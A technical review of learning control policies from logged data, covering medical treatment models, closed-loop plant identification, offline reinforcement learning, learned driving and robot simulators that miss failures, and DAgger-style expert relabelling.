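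Decisions in the simulator came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. Fatemi and colleagues also used four-hour averages for their sepsis patients, but nobody has shown that reversed events explain their flags.

### Evidence without patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies. Only three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, which follows patients after the policy is put to use. Two more used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

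Even a cautious study can depend on the assumption that the record contains the reasons for doctors' decisions. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used 36,570 hospital stays to learn when to give drugs that remove excess fluid. Their method grouped patients' conditions into 60 states and avoided treatments with little evidence behind them. The resulting policy left the decision to the doctor in 36 states, recommended what most doctors already did in 22, and differed substantially in only two. Where it differed, they estimated that mortality would fall from 3.8% to 2.2%.

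Lee and colleagues' main evaluation gives more weight to past patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. If those doctors were responding to something unrecorded, the policy's estimated performance will include the effect of their judgement. They also grouped the data into daily windows and assumed that each decision depended on the previous window. They started the windows at 6 a.m. because most ward rounds happen soon afterwards. This should reduce the number of reversed events, but it won't catch responses to an afternoon crisis.

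### Imitating 700,000 visits

Some researchers imitate doctors directly instead of estimating the effects of treatment. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict what clinicians would record and order. The data covered 707,598 visits to one American health system by 63,176 people aged 65 or over. For each visit, the network gave probabilities for 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests, scans and referrals.

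The model predicted diagnoses very well, with an overall AUC of 0.995, or 0.896 when rare diagnoses counted as much as common ones. It predicted orders less well, with an overall AUC of 0.812. Much of its success with diagnoses came from the patient's history. Removing earlier diagnoses from the inputs lowered the equally weighted AUC from 0.896 to 0.651. A model can predict many diagnoses by repeating the ones on file, which resembles the copycat problem, although the repetition is usually correct for a chronic disease such as diabetes.

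Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits without knowing whether each list of diagnoses and orders came from a model or from the patient's own clinician. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. Streiffer and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat the two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. The model's diagnoses met that standard, with about 0.3 more disagreements per visit than the treating clinicians' diagnoses, but its orders missed it, with about 1.3 more. Some of the disagreements over orders may reflect a choice between equally suitable tests.

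The study also tested whether imitating better experts helps. Streiffer and colleagues asked clinicians to name colleagues who were especially good at diagnosis, selected 25 from the 93 responses, and continued training a copy of the network on their visits. The extra training didn't improve overall accuracy. The AUC for diagnoses fell slightly, from 0.995 to 0.991, and the equally weighted figure fell from 0.896 to 0.823. The reviewers' disagreements with the two models did not differ significantly.

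Despite these results, the recommended clinicians may have been better than their colleagues. The AUC measured agreement with all clinicians, so the specialised network's score fell wherever the 25 made a better decision than most. The 25 may also have seen more complicated patients. The researchers tested the specialised network separately on visits to the 25 but not the general one, so the scores can't show which network imitated the 25 better.

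The blinded review measured whether clinicians agreed with the lists, not whether the diagnoses were correct. Streiffer and colleagues warn that the network may have inherited common oversights, such as missed delirium, heart failure and depression in older patients. Reviewers who tend to overlook the same conditions would not mark them as missing.

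## Industrial control: why a steady plant reveals little about itself

A chemical plant's logs can include everything its controller acted on and still not show how the plant responds to the controller's actions. Most plants run on control loops, in which a sensor measures something such as a level or a temperature, and a controller moves a valve to keep the measurement at a target called the set-point. The controller is usually a short formula that uses only logged values, so an imitator can copy it almost exactly. But an engineer who wants to improve the controller, or predict what a different one would do, needs a model of the plant, and good control removes much of the variation needed to build that model.

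### Three plants with the same log

Let y(t) be the distance of a tank's level from its set-point at step t, and u(t) the distance of the valve from its usual position. Suppose that

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step if the valve stays put, and b is the effect of opening the valve by one unit. If the controller always sets u(t) = −K·y(t), then

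$$y(t+1) = (a - bK)\,y(t) + \text{noise}$$

The log therefore fixes only the single number a − bK. If K is 0.8 and the log gives 0.6, at least three very different plants fit equally well:

| Plant | a | b | a − bK with K = 0.8 | With the valve left alone | With K raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Deviations persist | Deviations vanish in one step |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Deviations grow by 40% a step | Deviations change sign and shrink by 40% a step |
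| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | Deviations shrink by 80% a step | Deviations grow by 20% a step |

In plant C the valve works backwards, and the controller has been slowing the recovery. An engineer who assumes plant A might raise K to 2 for faster control, which would make plant C unstable. A longer log would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6. The tank operator's two explanations had the same problem, but the unknown here is the plant rather than the reason for the action.

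Most engineers know which way a valve works, so they can rule out plant C but not A or B. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that a controller may make it impossible to determine parameters that an engineer could determine without one. The answer then depends partly on what the engineer already knows about the plant and the controller.

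### What breaks the tie

The log lacks excitation, which is variation in the valve or the set-point that is rich enough to separate the valve's effect from the plant's own behaviour. Any of the following would distinguish the three plants:

- **A set-point change.** If an operator raises the set-point by one unit, the controller opens the valve by an extra 0.8. On the next step the level moves by 0.4 in plant A, 0.8 in plant B and −0.4 in plant C, apart from noise.
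- **A switching controller.** If K is 0.4 on some days, a − bK on those days is 0.8, 1.0 or 0.4.
- **A small test signal.** If the engineer adds 0.1 to the valve position at random moments, the level shifts by an average of 0.05, 0.1 or −0.05 one step later.
- **A delay.** If the valve acts one step late, the level follows y(t+1) = a·y(t) − bK·y(t−1) + noise. Now a and bK multiply different measurements, so ordinary operation reveals both.

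*Teaching data-driven control* (2023) warns that a model fitted under a fixed controller is often unreliable, and recommends adding a test signal to the controller's output. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes a cooling controller that moved each of its controls at random within a limited range and could run the cooling safely after a few hours. It then used its model to plan ahead. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this kind of planning with a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres.

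### How much excitation a PID loop needs

Large random tests disturb production and worry the operators, so Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, worked out the least variation needed to identify a plant while its controller is running. They studied the standard industrial controllers. A PI controller responds to the current error and the sum of past errors, and a PID controller also responds to the error's rate of change.

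With a PI controller, the valve position is no longer a fixed multiple of the level, which would already break the tie in the example above. Realistic models have more unknowns, because they also describe how disturbances build up and fade. The required set-point signal depends on its order, which is roughly the number of unknowns it can separate. A single step has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2. For a plant that settles gradually after a valve movement, with one time constant, the minimum order is

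$$n_{\text{PI}} = n_D + 2 - n_k, \qquad n_{\text{PID}} = n_D + 1 - n_k$$

where n_D is the complexity of the disturbance model and n_k is the plant's delay, counted in samples. With n_D = 1 and no delay, a PID loop needs a sine wave and a PI loop needs something slightly richer. With a delay of three samples, neither needs any set-point change. Faster sampling therefore helps if the plant has a real delay, since the same delay then spans more samples.

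Shardt and Huang tested this on a simulated heated tank with a time constant of 200 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds. Without a set-point change, their estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of 90 seconds. One step change halfway through the run reduced it to about 5.5 seconds. The real difference was larger, because they discarded estimates above 400 seconds, which occurred only in runs without a step.

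### Searching three years of plant records

Plants do change their set-points sometimes, so an old log may contain useful stretches. Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, searched 37 months of records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant, about 1.15 billion samples. Their program applied five checks, starting with the cheapest:

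1. The loop stayed in automatic or manual mode for long enough.
2. The set-point moved (in automatic mode) or the valve moved (in manual mode).
3. The measurement then varied noticeably.
4. The data could support a stable fit, in which small errors would not swing the estimates wildly.
5. Past valve positions helped to predict the measurement.

The last check is a test of Granger causality, which asks whether one variable's past improves predictions of another beyond what the second variable's own past provides. The program fitted a model with ten terms for past valve positions and ten for past measurements. If the valve had no effect, its ten coefficients θ_b should be zero apart from noise. The test combines them into

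$$s = \theta_b^{\top}\,\Sigma_b^{-1}\,\theta_b$$

where Σ_b describes the uncertainty in the coefficients. The program accepted an interval only if s rose above 23.2, a value that pure noise would exceed about 1% of the time in a single test.

This check caught a misleading stretch of data from a temperature loop in manual mode. The valve had barely moved, but an outside disturbance made the temperature vary widely, and the data passed the first four checks. The check is still weaker evidence than an intervention. If operators open a valve whenever they see trouble coming upstream, the valve's position will predict the trouble even if the valve has no effect on it.

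The program marked about 1.45% of the samples as useful. Nearly all of these came from flow loops in automatic mode, whose set-points changed often. The other useful samples made up only about 0.02% of the record. In just over three years, the 50 temperature loops yielded 41 useful intervals in automatic mode, and the 54 level loops yielded 146.

These low figures partly reflect the second check, which excludes automatic operation at a constant set-point. Bittencourt and colleagues chose this rule because, in their experience, such data very rarely produce useful models. They also show that the resulting bias is hard to reduce, because doing so would require noise to move the valve more, which usually conflicts with good control. The intervals that passed seem to be good ones. They included every known period when the plant's engineers ran deliberate experiments, and models fitted to the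 selected data closely matched the models from those experiments.

### Learning from start-ups and grade changes

Start-ups and grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product specification to another, take the plant through much more of its range than steady running does. They also rely on a few experienced operators, many of whom are retiring. Logs of these operations are therefore a natural place to try offline reinforcement learning, but *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) points out that this method can only join fragments of recorded operations into a better sequence, and can't learn an operation that the record lacks.

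*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) compared offline reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning on a simulated polymer reactor. The logs came from 100 simulated runs per task, each under a PI controller with random settings. On a scale where the worst logged run scores 0 and the best scores 100, the logged runs for the hardest grade change averaged 41.4. Behavioural cloning scored 4.7 because it reproduced the sluggish responses common in the data. Implicit Q-learning, an offline method that gives more weight to actions with better outcomes, scored 88.4.

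Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, present a method that tries to beat the best recorded run. It first learns a value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting less. The training targets are the totals that followed each recorded action. At each step the controller then chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

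The second term keeps the controller near the historical data. It comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild logged combinations of state and action. The network tends to rebuild unfamiliar combinations badly, so its error φ serves as a penalty for departing from the logged data. The third term discourages sudden moves, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

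The value function assumes that the old way of operating resumes after the chosen action. Since the controller makes a fresh choice every 30 minutes, it can still combine good moves from different runs. In simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor, HOFLON's average reward was 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the logged runs and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning. HOFLON's average also beat the best logged run, both in this task and in a simulated grade change on a paper machine. But the logged runs came from simulated PI controllers with random settings, not human operators, so the results don't show that HOFLON can outperform an expert.

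### Staying near the data

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues tested how much the autoencoder mattered by running 15 simulated start-ups with its penalty and 15 without. None failed with the penalty, and four failed without it. In one typical state, the penalty varied by only 0.024 across the available actions, while the predicted reward varied by 247. The penalty still mattered because HOFLON's value function consists of decision trees, which predict exactly the same reward for whole blocks of actions, so a tiny penalty could determine which action in a block was chosen.

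Chan and colleagues replaced both parts with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction μ a standard deviation σ, which is generally larger far from the data. The controller maximises μ − κσ, minus the same penalty for sudden moves, so a larger κ penalises unfamiliar actions more heavily.

With κ = 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. The coolant had stayed between 340 and 345 kelvin in all 100 logged runs, but in these 13 the controller raised it to the maximum of 400. The reaction ran away and the reactor passed 550 kelvin. The reactor had not exceeded about 360 kelvin in any logged run, so the data contained no example of a runaway. With κ = 3, no start-up failed and the reactor stayed below 356 kelvin. The lowest total reward among these start-ups was 13,398, compared with 12,327 for the best logged run.

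Accuracy on logged data did not predict how safely a controller behaved. A second version of the Gaussian process, which made different assumptions about how smoothly rewards vary, was just as accurate on held-out start-ups. After the first 20 hours with κ = 2, the first version stayed within familiar conditions, while the second was typically outside them the whole time. Chan and colleagues tested only one simulator, always from the same starting state, and varied only the sensor noise. They also chose κ = 3 using the same noise sequences they used to report the results.

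### Policies on real plants

Some policies learned from logs have controlled real equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment of offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14% to 21%.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe two more cases. One policy controls acidity in open photobioreactors, which grow microorganisms in light. It began as a clone of a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily on the real system, where it tracked its target better with less control effort. The other controls temperature in an industrial distillation column and learned from historical operating data before training further online. Both policies kept learning from the consequences of their own actions, so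 their results can't show how well they would have performed after learning from the logs alone.

Before connecting a new policy to a plant, engineers could try to estimate its performance from old logs, as Lee and colleagues did with hospital records. This method gives more weight to runs in which the old controller acted as the new policy would have. But Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same situation. If the new policy would have chosen differently, the run gets zero weight in the estimate.

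Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz suggest a shadow trial, in which the learned controller proposes moves while the existing controller stays in charge. Engineers could see where the two disagree and reject obviously dangerous proposals. They would not learn what the rejected moves would have done, because the plant would still respond only to the existing controller.

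## Learned simulators and value estimates that have never seen a failure

An engineer who can't safely try an action on a real plant could try it in a learned simulator, often called a world model, which is trained on logs to predict what follows an action. A planner can use the simulator to compare several actions, then carry out the action with the best predicted outcome. Engineers also use learned simulators to test finished policies. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested policies for a surgical robot this way in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* because real trials are slow and costly.

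The simulator learns from the same record of a careful expert's driving, so it can't be relied on to supply the consequences that the record leaves out. Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a pedestrian, and the driver braked and stopped every time. The rules "cars stop when the driver brakes" and "cars stop when there is a pedestrian ahead" both predict all 1,000 endings. If a planner simulates driving on without braking, the braking rule predicts a collision, but the pedestrian rule predicts that the car stops anyway, which makes driving on look as safe as braking.

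In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a general problem: if the data show only one action in each situation, a model can fit every outcome without learning how outcomes depend on actions.

### Missing collisions in driving simulators

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two published simulators, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. Each simulator received one camera frame and the path the car actually drove, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a short video predicting what would happen next. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Reviewers who didn't know which simulator had produced each video marked whether it showed a collision.

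Vista and GEM rarely predicted the collision from any starting point. Even when started half a second before impact, Vista showed it in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own simulator, which they call a neutral world model, showed it in 86%. They trained it on routine driving and real accident videos, and crashes made up 41% of the training examples. They also gave extra weight in the training loss to parts of the image containing other road users.

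In the crash-free videos from Vista and GEM, the car most often left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed and the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes for both simulators. Sometimes the other road user changed course or disappeared. In one recording, a van crossed in front of the car and the two collided. Vista made the van vanish, while GEM stopped the car.

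A simulator that stops the car when the input action is to continue behaves like the pedestrian rule. It predicts how the scene usually ends and partly ignores the action, so a planner that uses it to evaluate driving on gets a prediction about stopping.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions predicted 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions on similar, crash-free footage | 2% | 2% | 8% |
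| Average score of chosen paths (best possible 0.959) | 0.637 | Not tested | 0.783 |
| Correct choices before a pedestrian dummy crossed | 100% | Not tested | 90% |
| Correct choices as the dummy crossed | 30% | Not tested | 100% |

The false-collision test used 50 clips, so the rates correspond to four false collisions for the neutral model and one for each of the others, too few to establish a difference. On 100 clips of ordinary city driving, no simulator had a false-collision rate above 1%. But real crashes are so rare that even a 1% rate could produce far more false collisions than true ones, and some of the false ones would cause needless braking.

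### Choosing a path with the simulator

The researchers then used Vista and the neutral model to choose between paths proposed by two driving policies. They selected 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The simulator generated a four-second future for each path, and a formula scored it:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5\,M + 5\,P + 2\,C}{12}$$

Here M is higher the longer the car keeps a safe distance, P measures appropriate progress and C measures comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. If there is such a conflict after t seconds, S is t/8, so a conflict after two seconds cuts the score to at most a quarter of its value without the conflict. If the simulator leaves the conflict out of its video, the path is not penalised for it.

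Given how the researchers selected the scenes, picking a path by coin toss would score about 0.48 to 0.58. Vista scored 0.637, only a little better. The neutral model scored 0.783, which implies that it picked the better path in roughly four scenes out of five.

In a test with real sensor data, a safety operator drove a research van while somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a cart. The researchers took ten moments from each of six trials, half before the crossing and half during it. At each moment, they compared the operator's action with an alternative and counted the operator's action as correct. During the crossing, the neutral model chose to brake at all 30 moments and Vista at nine. In one example, the neutral model's futures gave driving on a score of 0.06 and braking 0.98. Vista's futures gave driving on 0.75 and braking 0.59, because the gap to the dummy never closed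 in its video.

The neutral model made three mistakes before the crossing. It braked too early each time, at the last moment before the dummy moved.

The 60 moments come from only six staged trials and are closely related, so the sample is small. The simulators also never controlled the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for a moving car, and it covers only the view ahead.

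The test accidents behind the 86% result came from the same collection as the training accidents, so the neutral model had been trained on that style of footage. Its low rate of false collisions on crash-free clips from that collection suggests that it wasn't responding to style alone. Vista and GEM also differ from the neutral model in design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the accident videos.

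### Robot arms that always succeed

Simulators for robot arms show a similar bias. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful actions so that they should fail, for instance by making the gripper release an object too soon, and measured how often 12 simulator configurations showed the failure. Further training, mostly on successes, raised one simulator's score for completing normal tasks from 14 to 92 but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version of the same simulator scored 12.8 on failures both before and after the extra training.

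Xu and colleagues ran the altered actions in a physics simulator to confirm which ones failed. A published model that assigns each action sequence a value between failure and success rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures as successes. On average, it gave successful actions a value only 0.002 higher than failing ones.

Lower predictions wouldn't necessarily fix this. On a set of longer tasks, the same model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of real successes as failures, so it still couldn't tell good actions from bad ones. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found a related problem in tests of seven simulators. A simulator can match a policy's real success rate but be wrong about how the policy fails or under what conditions it starts to fail.

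Some evidence suggests that a simulator can predict failures even when its fine-tuning data contains none. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a simulator fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations that still generated realistic failures, such as missed grasps and arms that stopped short of the target. Prophet may have learned enough about motion and contact from the data it trained on before fine-tuning. The lack of failures is most dangerous when the simulator has only the log to learn from.

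### A walking robot that never fell in the data

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh examined how this problem affects finished policies. The training data had 10,000 rows and no falls, and came from 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground by ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained three single-network simulators on this recording, then used reinforcement learning to train policies inside them. Finally, Singh tested the policies in a separate, hand-built physics model.

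Inside the learned simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Even with the robot's true movements as input, the simulators predicted at most 12% of the falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away.

The rewards inside the simulators did not predict which policies would fail. The three failed policies earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the version of the simulator released by the system's developers earned only 2.07 in its own simulator but fell in just 10% of physical episodes.

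Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for gaits that score well in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts success for one gait in 1,000, a search through many thousands is likely to find one of these errors. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' own walking policy. The lack of falls was only one cause. Another was that just 12.8% of the speeds and turns used in policy training were close to recorded ones.

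### Why the uncertainty penalty failed

The developers handle unfamiliar states by giving the simulator five prediction heads and subtracting their disagreement from the reward. Singh rebuilt this version on the same recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still, and the other fell in every physical episode. For the second policy, the simulator had gone to the opposite extreme and predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17.

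In the developers' released simulator, disagreement among the five heads ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. A well-calibrated estimate's range should contain the true outcome 68% of the time. To achieve that, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight can correct both. The heads also share most of their network, which limits how far they can disagree.

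Singh then generated 6 million steps of data in the physics model, including random motion and policies that often fell. The new simulators predicted ordinary walking fairly accurately, but they now produced too many falls. The developers' policy fell in one of 80 physical episodes, but in 15.5% of episodes in one of the new simulators. A policy trained in that simulator learned to end each episode after a single step, because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

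Singh attributes part of this to poor scaling of the data and too little training, so the result doesn't show that data with falls are useless. The audit covers one robot and one gait, with short policy training and no tests on hardware.

### When avoiding the unknown is enough

Many offline reinforcement learning methods learn a value function directly from the log, as HOFLON does, and don't use a simulator. The log contains no evidence about actions nobody took, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. Many of these methods are therefore pessimistic, meaning they lower the estimates for actions that are rare or missing in the log.

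Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward is wrong. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true values with the sign reversed, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on wrong rewards often outperformed both behavioural cloning and the policy that had collected the data. Some outperformed policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, though none of those rewards encouraged this.

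Li and colleagues explain the result by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

where V is the expected total over time, with later steps counting less, and r̃ is the possibly wrong reward. The cost c is 1 for any state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore maximises the reward it was given, but only among behaviours that stay within the data in the long run. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though it is simply an effect of the penalty.

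Suppose a full run lasts 100 steps and recording stops when the robot falls. Every recorded step has a reward of 0, and the method assigns −1 to every step without data. A run that ends in a fall after ten steps then scores −90, while a full run scores 0. The policy learns to stay upright because recordings of upright robots are longer.

This depends on how the data represent the end of a run. When the reward is negated, each step of good walking gets a negative reward, so a fall that ends the run would look like a way to avoid further losses. In the wrong-reward tests on Hopper and a two-legged walker, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions, so the method had no data on what followed a fall.

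Cloning lacks this protection. A cloned policy can choose a recorded action that leads to the point where the recording stopped, because its loss doesn't account for what happens after each action. In a grid world with lava, where the runs that touched lava ended early, cloning failed while the pessimistic method reached the goal with all three wrong rewards.

### What the data must contain

Good performance with a wrong reward requires pessimism, data that include the states and actions of the best policy, and what Li and colleagues call a positive bias in those data. When this bias is strongest, every behaviour that stays within the data is close to the best possible.

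Many of the Hopper and walker data sets had this bias because falls cut the bad runs short. Expert data have it for a different reason, which is that a policy can stay within the data only by following the expert. HalfCheetah's runs all had the same length, and policies trained on its non-expert data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Results were also worse on Hopper and walker data collected by many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data and some of them were poor. The choice of algorithm also mattered, and one called CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker.

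The conditions for safety alone are weaker. The data must contain only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within them. A success filter can then be useful. In what they describe as preliminary results, Li and colleagues removed every step with a safety cost from the data for a set of benchmark tasks and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialised safety method for each task, and their safety costs were generally low, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

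The same filter would harm a learned simulator, which needs the removed steps to predict what goes wrong. A pessimistic method can work without information about why an action is missing from the data, as long as it avoids that action.

Li and colleagues' proof also covers some methods that train policies in a learned simulator with a penalty for uncertainty, but their experiments didn't include any. Singh's results show how much such methods depend on the size of the penalty. The proof also doesn't address how hard it is in practice to find a policy that stays within the data.

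### The price of staying close

A pessimistic policy treats every unfamiliar action as dangerous, including harmless ones and improvements the expert never tried. With data from a single careful expert, it can do little more than reproduce the expert's behaviour. More varied data lets it choose from more actions, but it then needs a better reward to choose well. Li and colleagues also warn that a pessimistic method can preserve social biases in the data, which relabelling the rewards won't easily remove.

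The guarantee also assumes that the policy will run under the same conditions that produced the log. Suppose the operator of the chemical plant's tank never let the level fall below 50%, and the plant then doubles its flow, which lowers the highest safe level to 40%. A pessimistic policy that ignores the flow would keep the tank near 60%, because 40% doesn't appear in the log. A blockage could then trip the plant. If the policy accounts for the flow, every available action is unfamiliar, and pessimism alone gives it no reason to lower the level.

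## Asking the expert again: DAgger and takeovers

If the operator of the tank is still available, an engineer can ask what to do at double flow. It is harder to decide which situations to ask about, since there are far too many to cover and most will never come up. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the engineer narrows them down by running the policy and asking the expert about the states it reaches.

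### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording by behavioural cloning.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
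5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose a cloned driving policy drifts to the right. The system then records images from beside the kerb, which a careful driver's demonstrations would never include, and the expert labels them with a left turn. Retraining may fix the drift but expose another fault, such as entering bends too fast, and the next round collects examples of that.

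The first few policies make so many mistakes that they spend much of their time in states a better policy would never reach. DAgger can therefore let the expert control a random share of the steps during data collection, as long as that share dwindles over the rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

Let π_i be the policy that runs in round i. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of a policy π on the states from that round, using a loss at least as large as the rate at which π disagrees with the expert. After N rounds,

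$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

The left side is the average loss of the successive policies, each measured on the states it visits. On the right, ε_N is the loss of the best single policy on all the data together. The term γ_N, called regret, is the extra loss from having to choose each policy before seeing which states it leads to. If the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), retraining on all the data shrinks γ_N towards zero as the rounds accumulate. This condition generally doesn't hold for neural networks.

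At least one policy in the sequence does no worse than the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. This is the error rate used in the uTε bound. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the best policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost.

For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the T²ε bound for cloning is 1,000, which is the worst possible total loss and so guarantees nothing. If a mistake adds at most u = 5 to that total once the expert steps in, DAgger's bound is 5 plus the constant. But if the first wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u is 1,000 and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning. The expert can still label the states at the bottom of the cliff, but no action there helps.

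The comparison also assumes the same error rate in both bounds. DAgger's ε_N covers all the states its policies have reached, including by mistake, and it may be higher because a simple policy may be unable to copy the expert both on an open road and in every kind of skid. If the candidate policies include the expert's own, Foster and colleagues' proof applies, and it shows that extra labels need not help.

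The guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't limit the damage that earlier policies do while the system collects data.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and a simple linear policy learned to steer from small images of the game. Cloning didn't improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes.

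Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that switches at random among policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Falls did little harm in this test because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

The second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of any action. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings didn't show how to get free when stuck against one. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck this way, and more recordings of the planner made no difference. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner labelled those moments and later policies learned to get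 free.

With the best version of DAgger, Mario covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. In that version, the planner controlled half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Without the planner's help, Mario covered slightly less, 2,980 units, possibly because the early data contained many near-identical records of being stuck.

The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trains with the policy's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain was small, perhaps because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

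### Labelling without control

In the Mario test, the planner labelled about 100,000 states. A person working at the game's rate of five decisions a second would need about five and a half hours to label them. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) object in *Learning from Interventions* that much of this effort goes into states that neither the expert nor a good policy would ever visit.

DAgger and takeovers also require letting an unfit policy act. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts by a robot use up time, equipment and energy, and that people often have to supervise and reset the machine. A failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

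Even a good expert can give poor labels in real time. While the policy drives, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, which leads the expert to respond late and over-correct. An expert might turn the disconnected wheel by 10 degrees, see no response and turn it to 30, and training would then treat 30 degrees as the right answer. At 20 metres per second, a label that comes half a second late is meant for where the car was 10 metres earlier.

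An engineer with a good simulator can avoid these problems in the Goldilocks regime, where the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the policy reaches. For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that run the policy in the simulator to find which states it reaches, then adjust the training on stored demonstrations to match.

### Who decides when to switch

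Most later variants put the expert in real control part of the time. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert watches the policy and takes over whenever they see fit. The vehicle responds normally to the expert during a takeover, and only data from takeovers is used for training.

In other variants, the system decides when to ask the expert. *Expert Intervention Learning*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), lists several possible triggers, including low confidence, disagreement among a group of policies, and unfamiliar states. SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, trains a second network to predict when the policy is about to deviate too far from the expert, who then takes control. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, requests help when a state looks new or success looks unlikely, and adjusts its thresholds to fit a budget for the supervisor's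 time.

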